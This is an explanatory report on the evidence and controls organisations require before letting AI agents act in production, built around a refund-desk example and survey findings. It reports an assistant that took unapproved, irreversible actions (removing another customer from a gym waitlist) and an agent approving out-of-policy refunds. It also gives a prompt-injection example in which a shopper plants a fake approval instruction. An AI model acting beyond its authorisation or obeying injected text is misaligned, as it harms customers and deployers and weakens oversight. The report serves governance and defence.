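# What evidence engineers and enterprises require before putting AI agents into production

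## Copilots, agents and autonomous workflows, and who approves them

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works toward a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools. With the right tools, it can query a database, edit a file, send an email or move money. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. Much of this work takes place in production, meaning an organisation's live systems, data and customers rather than its test environment. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to use, as distinct from the developer of the model or the supplier of the agent. Because mistakes in production have real consequences, people inside and outside the deployer ask for evidence before it lets an agent act there. How much evidence they need depends on what the agent may do and who is watching when it acts.

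An imaginary retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day, each for at most $200. For each request, a person or software has to look up the order, apply the refund rules, pay or refuse, and reply to the customer. This is typical of the work companies give to agents. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes refunds among the actions that customer-support agents can handle. No single refund can hurt the retailer much, but a day's refunds can total $400,000, and a fault that repeats across requests costs far more than one clerk's mistake.

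### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers surround it with software that treats some of that text as requests for action. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The engineers first write a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and the software then handles the model's requests in a loop.

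1. The software sends the model the goal, the list of tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that software do something, with the name of a tool and the inputs for it.
3. The software checks the call against the deployer's rules, then runs it or refuses it.
4. The software adds the result, or the refusal, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

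The loop repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it, or until the run hits a limit.

Suppose a shopper writes that a $45 kettle arrived broken. The model first requests the order details, which the software fetches, and then the refund rules for damaged goods. Next, it requests a $45 refund. The software checks that the amount is within the $200 ceiling and issues the refund. Finally, the model replies to the shopper, and the run ends. A trace is the time-ordered record of a run, including its model calls, tool calls and results.

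According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit for building agents, a quick question takes one or two trips round the loop and a complex coding task can take dozens. The kit doesn't limit trips or spending unless the engineer sets a limit. If an action is refused, the run continues. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so a deployer who blocks one approach should ask which others are still available.

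The deployer has most control when checking a tool call before it runs, because nothing has happened yet. Some tools bypass this check. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and can run several calls before the deployer's software receives anything. The deployer can read afterwards what ran, but cannot inspect each call beforehand.

### Who carries out the action, and who is watching

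The same model and tools can be used in very different arrangements, distinguished by who carries out the action and who is watching when it happens.

| Setting | Who carries out the action | Who is watching | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | A person, after the system suggests or drafts | The person who acts | The system drafts a decision and a reply; a clerk reads them and makes the payment |
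| Agent | The software, at the model's request | A user who can follow the run and interrupt it | The system looks up orders and pays refunds while a clerk follows along and can stop it |
| Autonomous workflow | The software, at the model's request, after an event or a schedule starts the run | Nobody, during the run | Each incoming request starts a run, and money moves before any employee sees the case |

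Approval works differently in each row. A clerk using a copilot approves a refund by paying it. With an agent, the clerk may have to approve the refund at an approval gate, where the run stops until a person or an automatic check allows the action. If there is no gate, the clerk approves by not interrupting the run. In an autonomous workflow, the person who chose the trigger, tools and limits had already approved, perhaps months earlier, every run those settings permit.

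The last arrangement saves staff time. If a clerk needs two minutes to read a draft, reading 2,000 drafts a day takes about 67 hours. But the checking that the clerk did still has to happen somewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this the reduced-supervision paradox: less supervision makes the product more valuable, but it also increases reliance on the permissions, records and checks in the surrounding software, which the paper calls the harness.

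Elsewhere, these terms are used loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard meaning of "agent". They compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. An assistant that asks permission at every step could meet the second and arguably fail the first. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* is stricter still, reserving "agentic" for systems that act without human intervention. "Workflow" also varies in meaning. Anthropic uses it for a system whose steps a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an autonomous workflow in the table above is defined by having no human observer, and the model may choose every step.

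Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) draw a finer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They place the "copilot" metaphor at the operator end. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's capability, and illustrate this by describing how one agent with the same model, tools and request would behave at each level. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, drew on their work for the four degrees of human involvement in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). At the lowest degree of involvement, nobody approves the agent's actions as it works, and people may only audit them afterwards.

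A product's name is a poor guide to whether a company is using a copilot, an agent or an autonomous workflow. GitHub, the code-hosting company, launched Copilot in 2021 as autocomplete for programmers, which is a copilot in the strict sense. Under the same name, it then added an "agent mode" that edits files in the programmer's editor while the programmer works alongside, and later a version that works independently in the background, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user write a task once and have it run hourly, daily or weekly, or whenever somebody files a new issue.

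A single feature can fall into more than one of these settings. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* lists labelling new issues and repairing failing tests overnight among the feature's uses. The automation changes labels without anyone checking. It submits repairs as a draft pull request, a proposed change that a person still has to merge, and GitHub does not let the user who set up the automation approve it. By the two questions, labelling is an autonomous workflow and the repair is closer to a copilot's draft. It is therefore safer to classify actions than products. The refund system might look up orders and pay small sums without review, and leave the rest to a clerk.

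### Why ordinary software sign-off does not carry over

Companies already know how to approve software. Testers run a fixed version against a list of cases, a manager signs off that version, and any later change starts a new round. This works because a conventional program nearly always does the same thing given the same input and state, changes only when someone changes it, handles a customer's message as data, and can do only what a programmer wrote. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a conventional service, which receives a fully specified request and returns a bounded response, with an agent, which may receive an under-specified goal and work out for itself how to pursue it.

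A language model normally samples each piece of its output from a set of probabilities, so the same message about a broken kettle can lead to a refund in one run and a request for a photograph in another. Passing a test once shows that the agent can handle the case, but not how often it will.

The model behind an agent can also change without any action by the deployer. Engineers who use Anthropic's kit can specify a model by name; otherwise, they get whichever model is the default. Some suppliers don't offer this choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products and reports that in one of them, HubSpot's Breeze, the platform selects the model automatically. The supplier can therefore replace the model that decides the retailer's refunds while the retailer's own code stays the same. Beheshti and colleagues see no established practice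 for versioning agents or for detecting drift in their behaviour after a model update.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in text the agent reads so that the agent will follow them. For example, a shopper could end a complaint with a fake instruction from the retailer's management to approve the claim at once. A conventional refund form would only store this line, but a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text and may follow the instruction. GitHub reduces the risk by having its automations ignore, by default, events from users who lack permission to change the code. The refund desk cannot do the same because every request it handles comes from an outsider.

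The range of possible actions is the hardest of these to test, because nobody can list them all. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse. A tester who checked only whether the assistant could book a class would have recorded a success. Narrow tools reduce the problem by limiting what an agent can do, but an agent that can only read orders and pay refunds can still pay the wrong person or pay twice.

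Beheshti and colleagues go further and call current agentic systems unsuitable for enterprise and public-sector use. That is too sweeping for the refund desk. The rule that rejects any payment above $200 is ordinary code, and ordinary tests can establish whether it works. The people who approve the system need a different kind of evidence to judge whether the model pays the right customers, because those tests cannot establish that.

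### The people who must be convinced

A manager who has watched the refund copilot for a month and seen nothing odd may come to trust it. That feeling may be correct, but nobody else can check it, and it tends to grow with familiarity whether or not the error rate has fallen. Trust can also be a decision, in which a named person allows a particular system to take particular actions within stated limits, cites the evidence, and says what would reverse the decision. The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, proposes questions that move a team from the feeling toward the decision. How quickly will we know that we are wrong about what the system is doing? How cleanly can we undo it? What would prove that we are right? On the first question, a lack of complaints at the refund desk is weak evidence that the system isn't overpaying, because customers whom it wrongly refuses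 will often complain, but those whom it wrongly pays mostly won't.

The evidence has to satisfy people with different concerns, though in a small firm one person may have all of them. The engineer who builds or runs the system wants to know whether it works every time. Neither a good demonstration nor the agent's own account of what it did is enough to show that. Osmani warns against accepting an agent's summary of its work in place of a review, and would give agents more autonomy only as evidence accumulates.

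A security team assumes that something will go wrong and asks what the agent could reach when it does. Six national agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took that view in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It lists privilege, meaning what the agent has access to, as the first risk, followed by design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. According to the Directorate's summary, the agencies advise deploying agents in increments and keeping them to low-risk tasks.

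The business owner, the manager whose budget and customers the agent affects, wants to know who pays for its mistakes. IMDA's list of such mistakes includes erroneous, unauthorised and biased actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. A refund agent could cause any of these. For instance, it could refuse one group of shoppers more often than another, even if each decision looked defensible on its own.

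Internal and external auditors were not there when the agent acted, so they ask for evidence of what it did. Shi and DiFranzo note that auditors need to know which permissions and policy version applied at the time, whereas an engineer debugging the agent needs the full trace.

The customer, finally, is the organisation that buys the agent or a service built on it. It usually cannot run the supplier's tests itself, so it asks what the supplier has proved to others. Suppliers often make very little of this evidence public. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined as of the end of 2025, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no public information on third-party testing. The evidence is also split between supplier and customer. The supplier of an agent platform cannot foresee every way a retailer will use it, and the retailer cannot inspect the underlying model,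 so neither can answer all five questions alone.

### Observability, auditability and accountability

Discussions of agents in production use three terms that are easy to confuse. Observability is the ability to see, from traces and measurements, what a running system is doing. Auditability means that records are sufficient to establish what happened, whether it was allowed and who was responsible. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to answer for an action and put it right.

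Suppose a retailer's refund agent rejects a $180 claim. The system is observable if an engineer can open the trace and see that the model fetched the order, read the policy and refused the claim. Three months later, an auditor asks whether the refusal followed the policy in force that day. If the retailer kept the trace but not that version of the policy, it cannot answer, and the system is not auditable. Even if the records are complete and prove the refusal wrong, the shopper won't get the money until someone at the retailer has both the duty to reopen the case and the power to pay.

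Shi and DiFranzo argue that accountability means answering to someone who can question, judge and demand a correction, and that a log is at most evidence in that process. They reviewed 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, and recorded which features each one described clearly. Forty clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 described traces or monitoring. Only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, 2 a way to undo or repair the action, and 1 a way for an affected person to challenge it. A single coder did most of the work on a hand-picked sample, and the companies behind some of these systems may have controls they don't publish, so the figures show what builders of agents describe publicly rather than how common such controls are.

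The gap matters most to people who never dealt with the agent. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no access to the assistant or its trace. To contest the change, the customer would first have to learn that software had made it, and then find out whose software it was.

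## What engineers and enterprises say they require, and what they do

Companies seldom publish the conditions an agent had to meet before it went live, so most of what outsiders know comes from interviews and surveys. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account, drawn from engineers who had built agents already in use. Vendors, consultancies and a news outlet have surveyed managers and security staff on broader questions. Most of these sponsors sell products that the answers help to promote, which limits how much readers can rely on their figures.

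### How engineers run the agents they have deployed

Pan and colleagues, most of them university researchers, worked with IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and 6 with one in a pilot. Their 47-question online survey received 306 valid responses, but the main survey results are based on only the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on far fewer answers.

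| What the engineers reported | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The agent runs fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 |
| A language model judges the output | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check the output | 42% | 31 |
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 (interviewed teams) |

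A limit on steps stops an agent from straying far during a long job, such as repairing software, but it protects the refund desk much less. If a step is roughly one tool call, refunding the broken kettle takes three steps (fetch the order, fetch the rules, pay), so the agent has paid out the money long before a tenth step.

The engineers could name more than one way of evaluating an agent, and 74% named human checks. During development, subject experts help write test cases and correct the agent's answers. Many also make the final check once the system is live. One interviewed team's system recommends fixes for faults in an online service, and engineers carry them out. The team calls it an agent, though it works as a copilot. Other teams have a language model score each output. An expert then reviews the low-scoring outputs and a random share of the high-scoring ones.

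Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, which in this study means a curated list of tasks with the expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. Part of the reason is that building a benchmark set can take a long time. Two teams in fields without public data spent months collecting and labelling examples. Another reason is that teams can find out late whether the agent was right. A team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval learns of a mistake when somebody loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

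A retailer is better placed, because its files already hold thousands of refund claims with the clerks' decisions. Four of the five teams that built a benchmark set used similar material, such as old logs and support tickets. The files would also let the retailer compare the agent with its clerks. Only 39% of the surveyed engineers had compared their agent with the software or staff that would otherwise do the work, and without that comparison nobody can tell whether an agent that wrongly pays one claim in a hundred is worse than the clerks.

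With so little formal testing, the teams made their agents acceptable mainly by restricting them. Six of the 20 teams gave their agents only read access, so an agent could diagnose a fault and write a report but change nothing. Three used a sandbox, an isolated copy of the live system. One of these three has an agent that converts old code. The agent makes and tests its changes in the copy, and they reach the real code only after software has verified them. Sixteen teams fixed the order of the main tasks. The insurance agent, for instance, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it has freedom only within each task.

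Many teams also began with their own employees, because a colleague can catch an error before it reaches a customer. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. An automated refund desk lacks these safeguards because it must write to the payment system and deals directly with customers.

Pan and colleagues conclude that engineers achieve reliability through the design of the whole system, which is plausible, but their sample cannot prove it. They studied only agents that had reached a pilot or production, and teams whose agents failed earlier may have used the same restrictions. They interviewed teams mostly in the Americas, which they found by starting with their own professional contacts and following leads. Their funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, all of which sell AI services. The interviewed teams used models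 such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so engineers with the much stronger models of late 2026 may allow longer runs.

### Releasing changes without human review

In August 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat asked 140 of its readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents put code or system changes into production based on automated evaluations alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of those deploying agents either allowed this or were building toward it within a year, down from 75% in July. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

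The 56% includes 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes in August, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The other 24% were still building the means to do so.

VentureBeat did not use random samples. It surveyed two separate groups of people who had chosen to answer, and did not return to the same companies. The drop of 19 points could therefore come from a change in who answered. If managers whose agent had recently failed were keener than others to fill in a questionnaire about reliability, a month with more of them would look like growing caution, even if no company had changed its rules. About 118 of the August respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents, and July's survey had 108 respondents in all. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a drop between random samples of that size, but that calculation does not cover differences in who chose to answer.

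Plumb accounts for one difference between the groups, which is that more of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases. The figure fell among those respondents too, from 88% to 61%. The groups may also differ in other ways. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, and companies rarely adopt testing software that fast, so it is likelier that different companies answered. The share trusting automated evaluation also changed quickly, rising from 5% in June to 13% in July, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). The fall from 75% to 56% is therefore weak evidence that enterprises in general changed their minds.

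In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release reported at least one case in the previous year in which an agent or other language-model feature passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. This is not a failure rate, because a company with one bad release among fifty counts the same as a company whose only release went wrong. It also doesn't show how many faults the tests caught. It does suggest that passing an internal test is weak grounds for removing the reviewer. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier wave of 157 enterprises, half of which had shipped an agent that passed its tests and then failed a customer.

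### The conditions that companies name

Few surveys include a direct question about what an agent must have before it goes live. Thompson (2026), in *AI's Trust Crisis*, lists three top requirements: monitoring with alerts (72.7%), secure data handling (68%) and clear performance expectations (62.7%). Thompson gives no source for these figures. The first comes from Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI agents. Monte Carlo reports it as 73% on its own site, and TechIntelPro's *Monte Carlo Launches Agent Observability for AI Reliability* (2026), based on the company's announcement of 12 March, attributes it to Monte Carlo's survey. The other two figures probably come from the same source, since Thompson was writing about that announcement.

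The claim that most enterprises will not ship an agent without monitoring comes from a company that sells monitoring, which announced it while launching a monitoring product. The figure may still be right, because monitoring is a sensible requirement. But agreeing to it in a questionnaire is easy, and the answer doesn't show what kind of monitoring would satisfy the respondent. Monitoring could mean a chart of response times or an alert that goes off when the refund agent pays the same order twice.

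Other vendors' headlines need similar care. DataRobot (2026), which sells a platform for building and running agents, surveyed 413 practitioners and leaders and found that 98% had specific requirements for "accuracy, auditability, cost, or latency". That 98% would include a company that only caps response time as well as one that demands a full audit trail. Jitterbit, which advertises "accountable AI" and sells software that connects business systems, announced in *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026) that 47% of respondents call accountability the most important factor in choosing a tool. But its infographic shows that respondents could choose up to three factors, and that 47.3% chose accountability and 42.6% chose speed of implementation. More than half therefore did not put accountability in their top three.

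A sponsor's product can shape a survey's conclusion as well as its wording. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted a successful deployment better than spending or mature governance did, according to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. Dynatrace, which sells observability software, concluded from its own survey that observability supplies the facts that make human oversight effective. None of this shows that anyone invented an answer, but a sponsor chooses the questions, the possible answers and the headline result, and each choice can favour its product even if every number is accurate.

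Companies give agents narrow jobs and keep people for the hard cases. This finding deserves more confidence because sponsors with different products, and researchers with none, all reached it. Salesforce, which sells agents for sales and customer service, surveyed 2,025 decision-makers in May 2026. According to Collab365's summary, *Careful AI agent setup beats racing to launch, survey finds*, the leaders who saw returns soonest credited clean data, a narrowly defined job for the agent, and escalation paths to a person, set up before launch. *Bounded Autonomy*, from G2, which runs a software review marketplace, found that 54% of organisations mainly have people review exceptions, and that 77% of cases of sensitive work require human approval. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had made much the same choice.

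In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, 38% of respondents trusted agents with data analysis but only 20% with financial transactions. Financial transactions include both a $45 refund and a $4 million transfer, though, and a manager may well treat them differently. Lichtenberg (2025) reports on a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 leaders, in which 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes on their own. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon's cloud business sponsored that survey. Full trust is a high standard, and a careful manager might not place it in human staff either.

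### How many companies already let AI act alone

Estimates run from 13% to 59%. The lowest is from Dynatrace, and the highest is from a survey of 3,600 managers described in Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). The research firm Vanson Bourne ran that survey, which Gadgets Magazine's *79 percent of APAC firms say AI spending is too incremental* (2026) attributes to Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI and other technology projects. CIO Dive covered an earlier survey by Gartner, which sells research and advice to IT departments. The accounting and consulting firm EY published its own survey in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

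| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynatrace, late 2025 | 919 senior leaders | Organisations that rely only on fully autonomous agents | 13% |
| Gartner, 2025 | 360 IT application leaders | Those piloting, deploying or considering agents that need no human oversight | 15% |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members | Organisations that allow some unreviewed changes to production | 27% |
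| EY, December 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | Organisations whose agents may make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| Avanade, November 2026 | 3,600 managers at large companies | Managers whose AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes without approval | 54–59%, by type of AI |

Autonomy may have grown between 2025 and late 2026, but the table cannot show it because every row counts something different. Avanade's categories include predictive analytics and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed clerical steps, commonly without approval), neither of which is an agent. EY's figure comes closer to the refund desk, but a company that lets an agent approve one kind of decision counts the same as one that lets agents approve hundreds.

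### Where practice falls short of the stated requirement

Surveys that ask the same people about both requirements and practice allow a fairer comparison than separate surveys of different companies. EY published one in September (EY, 2026), detailed in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026). It questioned 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% had a formal policy on AI governance, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Among the 91% piloting or deploying agents, about half had not updated their policy to cover them, and 47% said that someone had bypassed governance at least once to meet a deadline.

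Respondents have little reason to make up that last admission, a breach of their own rules, and the real share may be higher, since some executives will not have heard about every shortcut. EY also found that 92% of organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review discovered problems. It has an interest in this result because it sells assurance, meaning independent reviews of whether controls work. The figure doesn't show how serious the problems were, though the reviews did change decisions about deployment.

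Surveys also disagree about how common AI policies are. EY's figure is 98%, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that 37% of security leaders work at organisations with a formal AI policy. EY's companies are unusually large, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Executives may also count a general statement of principles as a policy when security leaders would not.

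Monte Carlo's survey of 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees deals more directly with release. Sekuj (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them*, reports that 64% had deployed agents faster than their teams felt fully prepared to support. Only 46% of the engineers and architects surveyed worked in an organisation with documented, agreed criteria for when an agent is ready. Without such criteria, a delay is harder to defend than a release date, because an engineer who thinks a refund agent needs another month can't point to a requirement it has failed to meet.

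Many organisations also lack a way to stop an agent quickly. Monte Carlo stated in its March 2026 announcement that nearly a third of organisations could not disable or roll back a harmful agent within minutes, and that 14% could not do so at all. The refund desk's 2,000 daily requests come to about 83 an hour if they are spread evenly over the day. If a fault makes the agent pay every claim at the $200 ceiling, each hour's delay in stopping it costs up to about $16,700.

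EY's December survey, run with the research firm Oxford Economics, found a similar gap between the authority companies give agents and the control they have over them. While 41% let agents make or approve material decisions, only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* gives a higher figure from Deloitte, another accounting and consulting firm, which surveyed 3,235 leaders and found that 21% had mature governance for agents. The two firms applied different standards, and both sell help to companies that fall short, but neither found complete controls to be common.

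Human checking may be less common than managers believe. Dynatrace reports that a person verifies 69% of agents' decisions, but APMdigest notes that only 47% of respondents in the same survey named human review of outputs among their validation methods. Both figures can be true if a minority of companies review nearly everything and the rest check in some other way. The 69% is at least as likely to be a guess, since senior leaders have no easy way to count how many decisions somebody read.

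Some of the shortfall may be deliberate. A company that requires human approval for sensitive work but not for labelling tickets can look inconsistent in a survey that asks about "AI agents" in general. Haste accounts for another part. Pogorelec reports that in Avanade's survey, 87% of managers wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of those also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control, so about 79% of the whole sample wanted both. Companies will struggle to provide both unless they automate some of the checks or reserve the slow ones for agents that can do serious damage.

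The number of failures a company reports is a poor guide to the quality of its practices. In the Sinch survey, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a deployed agent, but the share rose to 81% among those with mature governance. The article on that survey attributes the higher figure to better visibility, which helps these companies notice when something breaks. If so, a supplier's record of never withdrawing an agent could mean either that its agents work well or that nobody is monitoring them.

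### What engineers and security staff put first

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, engineers ranked five categories of difficulty in building and running agents. Only 29 people answered. Eleven of them (38%) ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, first, while five (17%) put compliance and user trust first and one (3%) put transparency and governance first. The ranking measures difficulty rather than what engineers require before release, and an engineer may find compliance easy but still consider it essential.

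The categories make the result even harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues put records for auditing under "data and model integrity", and protection against attackers under "system integration and validation". An engineer most worried about either would have ranked those categories first, and would have seemed indifferent to governance and compliance.

Security staff describe different worries. Netskope (2026), which sells security software, found that 94% of respondents had gaps in their view of AI activity, and that only 7% of organisations had governance that enforces policy in real time. Dataconomy reports that 95% of 235 security chiefs and senior security leaders doubted they could detect or contain misuse of an AI agent, in a survey that Cybersecurity Insiders produced with Saviynt, which sells access-management software. Both surveys were conducted on behalf of security vendors and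 covered security questions, and the respondents had no option to answer that agents get things wrong too often.

The division looks less clear in surveys of mixed groups. Security risk was the most common barrier to mission-critical agents in DataRobot's survey of practitioners and leaders, at 73%. SecurityBrief US reports that 52% of the leaders Dynatrace surveyed named security, privacy or compliance as a barrier to production, and 51% named the difficulty of managing and monitoring agents at scale. That one-point gap is too small to show that leaders put security ahead of operations.

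A popular explanation for such differences is that people report the risks they would be blamed for. On this account, engineers cite agent failures because they have to repair them, and security chiefs cite breaches because they have to explain them. This fits the broad pattern, but there is little evidence for it.

The engineers' low ranking of compliance has a simpler explanation. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality ahead of security, and said they got security largely through design, for example by making the agent read-only. Engineers have less reason to worry about what an attacker could make an agent do if the agent cannot change anything. If this is right, engineers will rank security higher once their agents can write to live systems, regardless of who gets the blame.

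Monte Carlo's survey asked builders and leaders some of the same questions, so it allows a more direct check on whether people report the risks they are accountable for. Leaders were more confident than builders that controls were in place, whereas this explanation predicts that they would be more worried. Among leaders, 58% believed that their organisation had documented release criteria, against 46% of builders. For automated rollbacks or kill switches, eCommerceNews Australia gives figures of 62% for leaders and 52% for builders. Leaders may overstate the controls they are responsible for, which would be a different effect of blame from the one proposed, or they may only be further from the systems. Half of the senior leaders had discovered an agent using data or systems that they did not know about, although 82% said they had clear authority to intervene.

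The survey's results also differed by who was responsible for failures. Where the engineering team alone was responsible, 63% of builders had found agents with unauthorised access and 70% expected to rebuild much of what they had deployed. Where engineers explicitly shared responsibility with leadership, the figures were 39% and 22%. Engineers who bear the blame alone may be more alert to problems, or readier to complain about them. But Sekuj links shared responsibility to slower, more deliberate deployment, which may have left the second group with fewer problems to report. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

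A deployer can run a better test on its own agent with almost no effort. The retailer would give its engineer, security lead and finance manager the same list of ways refunds could go wrong, and have each rank the list alone. It would then decide who is responsible for each failure and have them rank the list again. If the rankings shift toward each person's new duties, concern about blame is affecting the answers. If the rankings don't change, the three probably know different things about the system, and the retailer should hear from all of them before it sets its conditions for release.

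## Deciding how much proof a given agent needs

Before testing an agent, a deployer can set the standard of proof and write down which results would block the release. To set the standard, the deployer lists every action the agent can take and rates each one by the worst loss it could plausibly cause, whether anyone can undo it, whom it affects, and how soon somebody would notice an error. The riskiest action determines the standard for the whole system.

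### Rating each action

The list should come from the agent's tools and permissions, since a job description leaves out whatever the agent could do by mistake. IMDA calls this range of possible actions the "action-space" in version 1.5 of its framework (June 2026) and separates it from autonomy, the freedom to decide how to reach a goal. The refund agent has few tools, so its list is short. An agent that works through a screen and browser can do almost anything a person could do at the same computer, so nobody could write such a list for it.

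| Action | Worst plausible loss | Can the retailer undo it? | Whom it hurts | When somebody would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Another customer's details end up in a reply | No, once the reply has gone | The other customer | Perhaps never |
| Pay a refund | $200 per claim, $400,000 per day | Only if the customer gives the money back | The retailer | Late, since overpaid customers seldom complain |
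| Refuse a claim | Up to $200, and the customer's loyalty | Yes, by paying later | The customer | When the customer complains |
| Send a reply | A false promise | No, but a clerk can send a correction | The customer, or the retailer if it keeps the promise | When the customer acts on it |

Of these actions, payment could do the most damage, mainly because the agent repeats it. A fault that makes the agent wrongly approve one claim in a hundred affects 20 claims and costs the retailer up to $4,000 a day. If the retailer takes 30 days to find the fault, the loss could reach $120,000. Such delays may be realistic, since Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* relays a CNBC report of a customer-service agent that approved refunds outside policy for weeks before anyone noticed.

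Reversibility is easy to overestimate. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: there is a full record of that state, whoever makes the repair can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A refund meets only the first condition. The retailer knows what it paid, but the customer has received the money and would have to cooperate to return it.

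Before letting an agent handle its own IT tickets, Dayos, a Singapore company that sells an agent platform, scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review every step, according to IMDA's case study. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

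Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible, but its scoring leaves out how soon an error would be noticed. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted wrongly, but by the next audit the recipient may already have read or copied the files.

The same tool can also be harmless or dangerous depending on its inputs. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) gives an example in which a narrow search and a bulk export can belong in different risk tiers even when both use one tool. The retailer could likewise rate refunds of up to $50 to the original payment card separately from all other refunds. Waghmare and Sufi give the strictest rating to any call their rules do not cover. They also advise that a rule for lowering a rating should describe exactly what it permits, because a call can be dangerous without containing an obviously dangerous word.

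If a deployer can't produce enough proof for the agent's worst action, it can stop the agent from taking that action. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) lists safer substitutes. The software can log the proposed action, calculate its effects without carrying it out, queue a draft for approval, or pause and call a person. If the refund agent had to queue every payment above $50, the most it could pay on one claim without a clerk's approval would fall from $200 to $50.

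*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection and recovery are not enough when an action could cause a loss that is both irreversible and larger than the firm will accept. The agent must have no permission to take that action, or the action must go through a separate process with its own authorisation.

A team should write down which results would block a release before testing begins, because a team with a launch date can usually find a reason to excuse a failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard file of evidence for each deployed agent, with pass-or-fail minimums called floors. If an agent fails any floor, its file can't be issued, however good its average result. The retailer's floors might rule out any payment above $200, any second payment for the same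 item, and any payment to an account that did not pay for the order. The retailer could also set a maximum rate of wrong payments, based on its clerks' own rate.

### What each setting requires

In every setting, the deployer has to show that the model's decisions are right often enough. The other evidence they need depends on who could catch a wrong decision.

| Setting | Further evidence the deployer needs | Result that should block release |
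|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Users have the time, information and skill to check each output, and they do check it | Users accept drafts with planted errors |
| Agent | Access limits hold, a user can interrupt a run, and the trace is complete | An action gets past a limit, continues after a stop, or leaves no record |
| Autonomous workflow | Everything required of an agent, plus automatic stops, alerts that reach someone, independent checks of results, and a tested way to undo them | A simulated fault triggers no stop or alert, the checks miss it, or the undo procedure fails |

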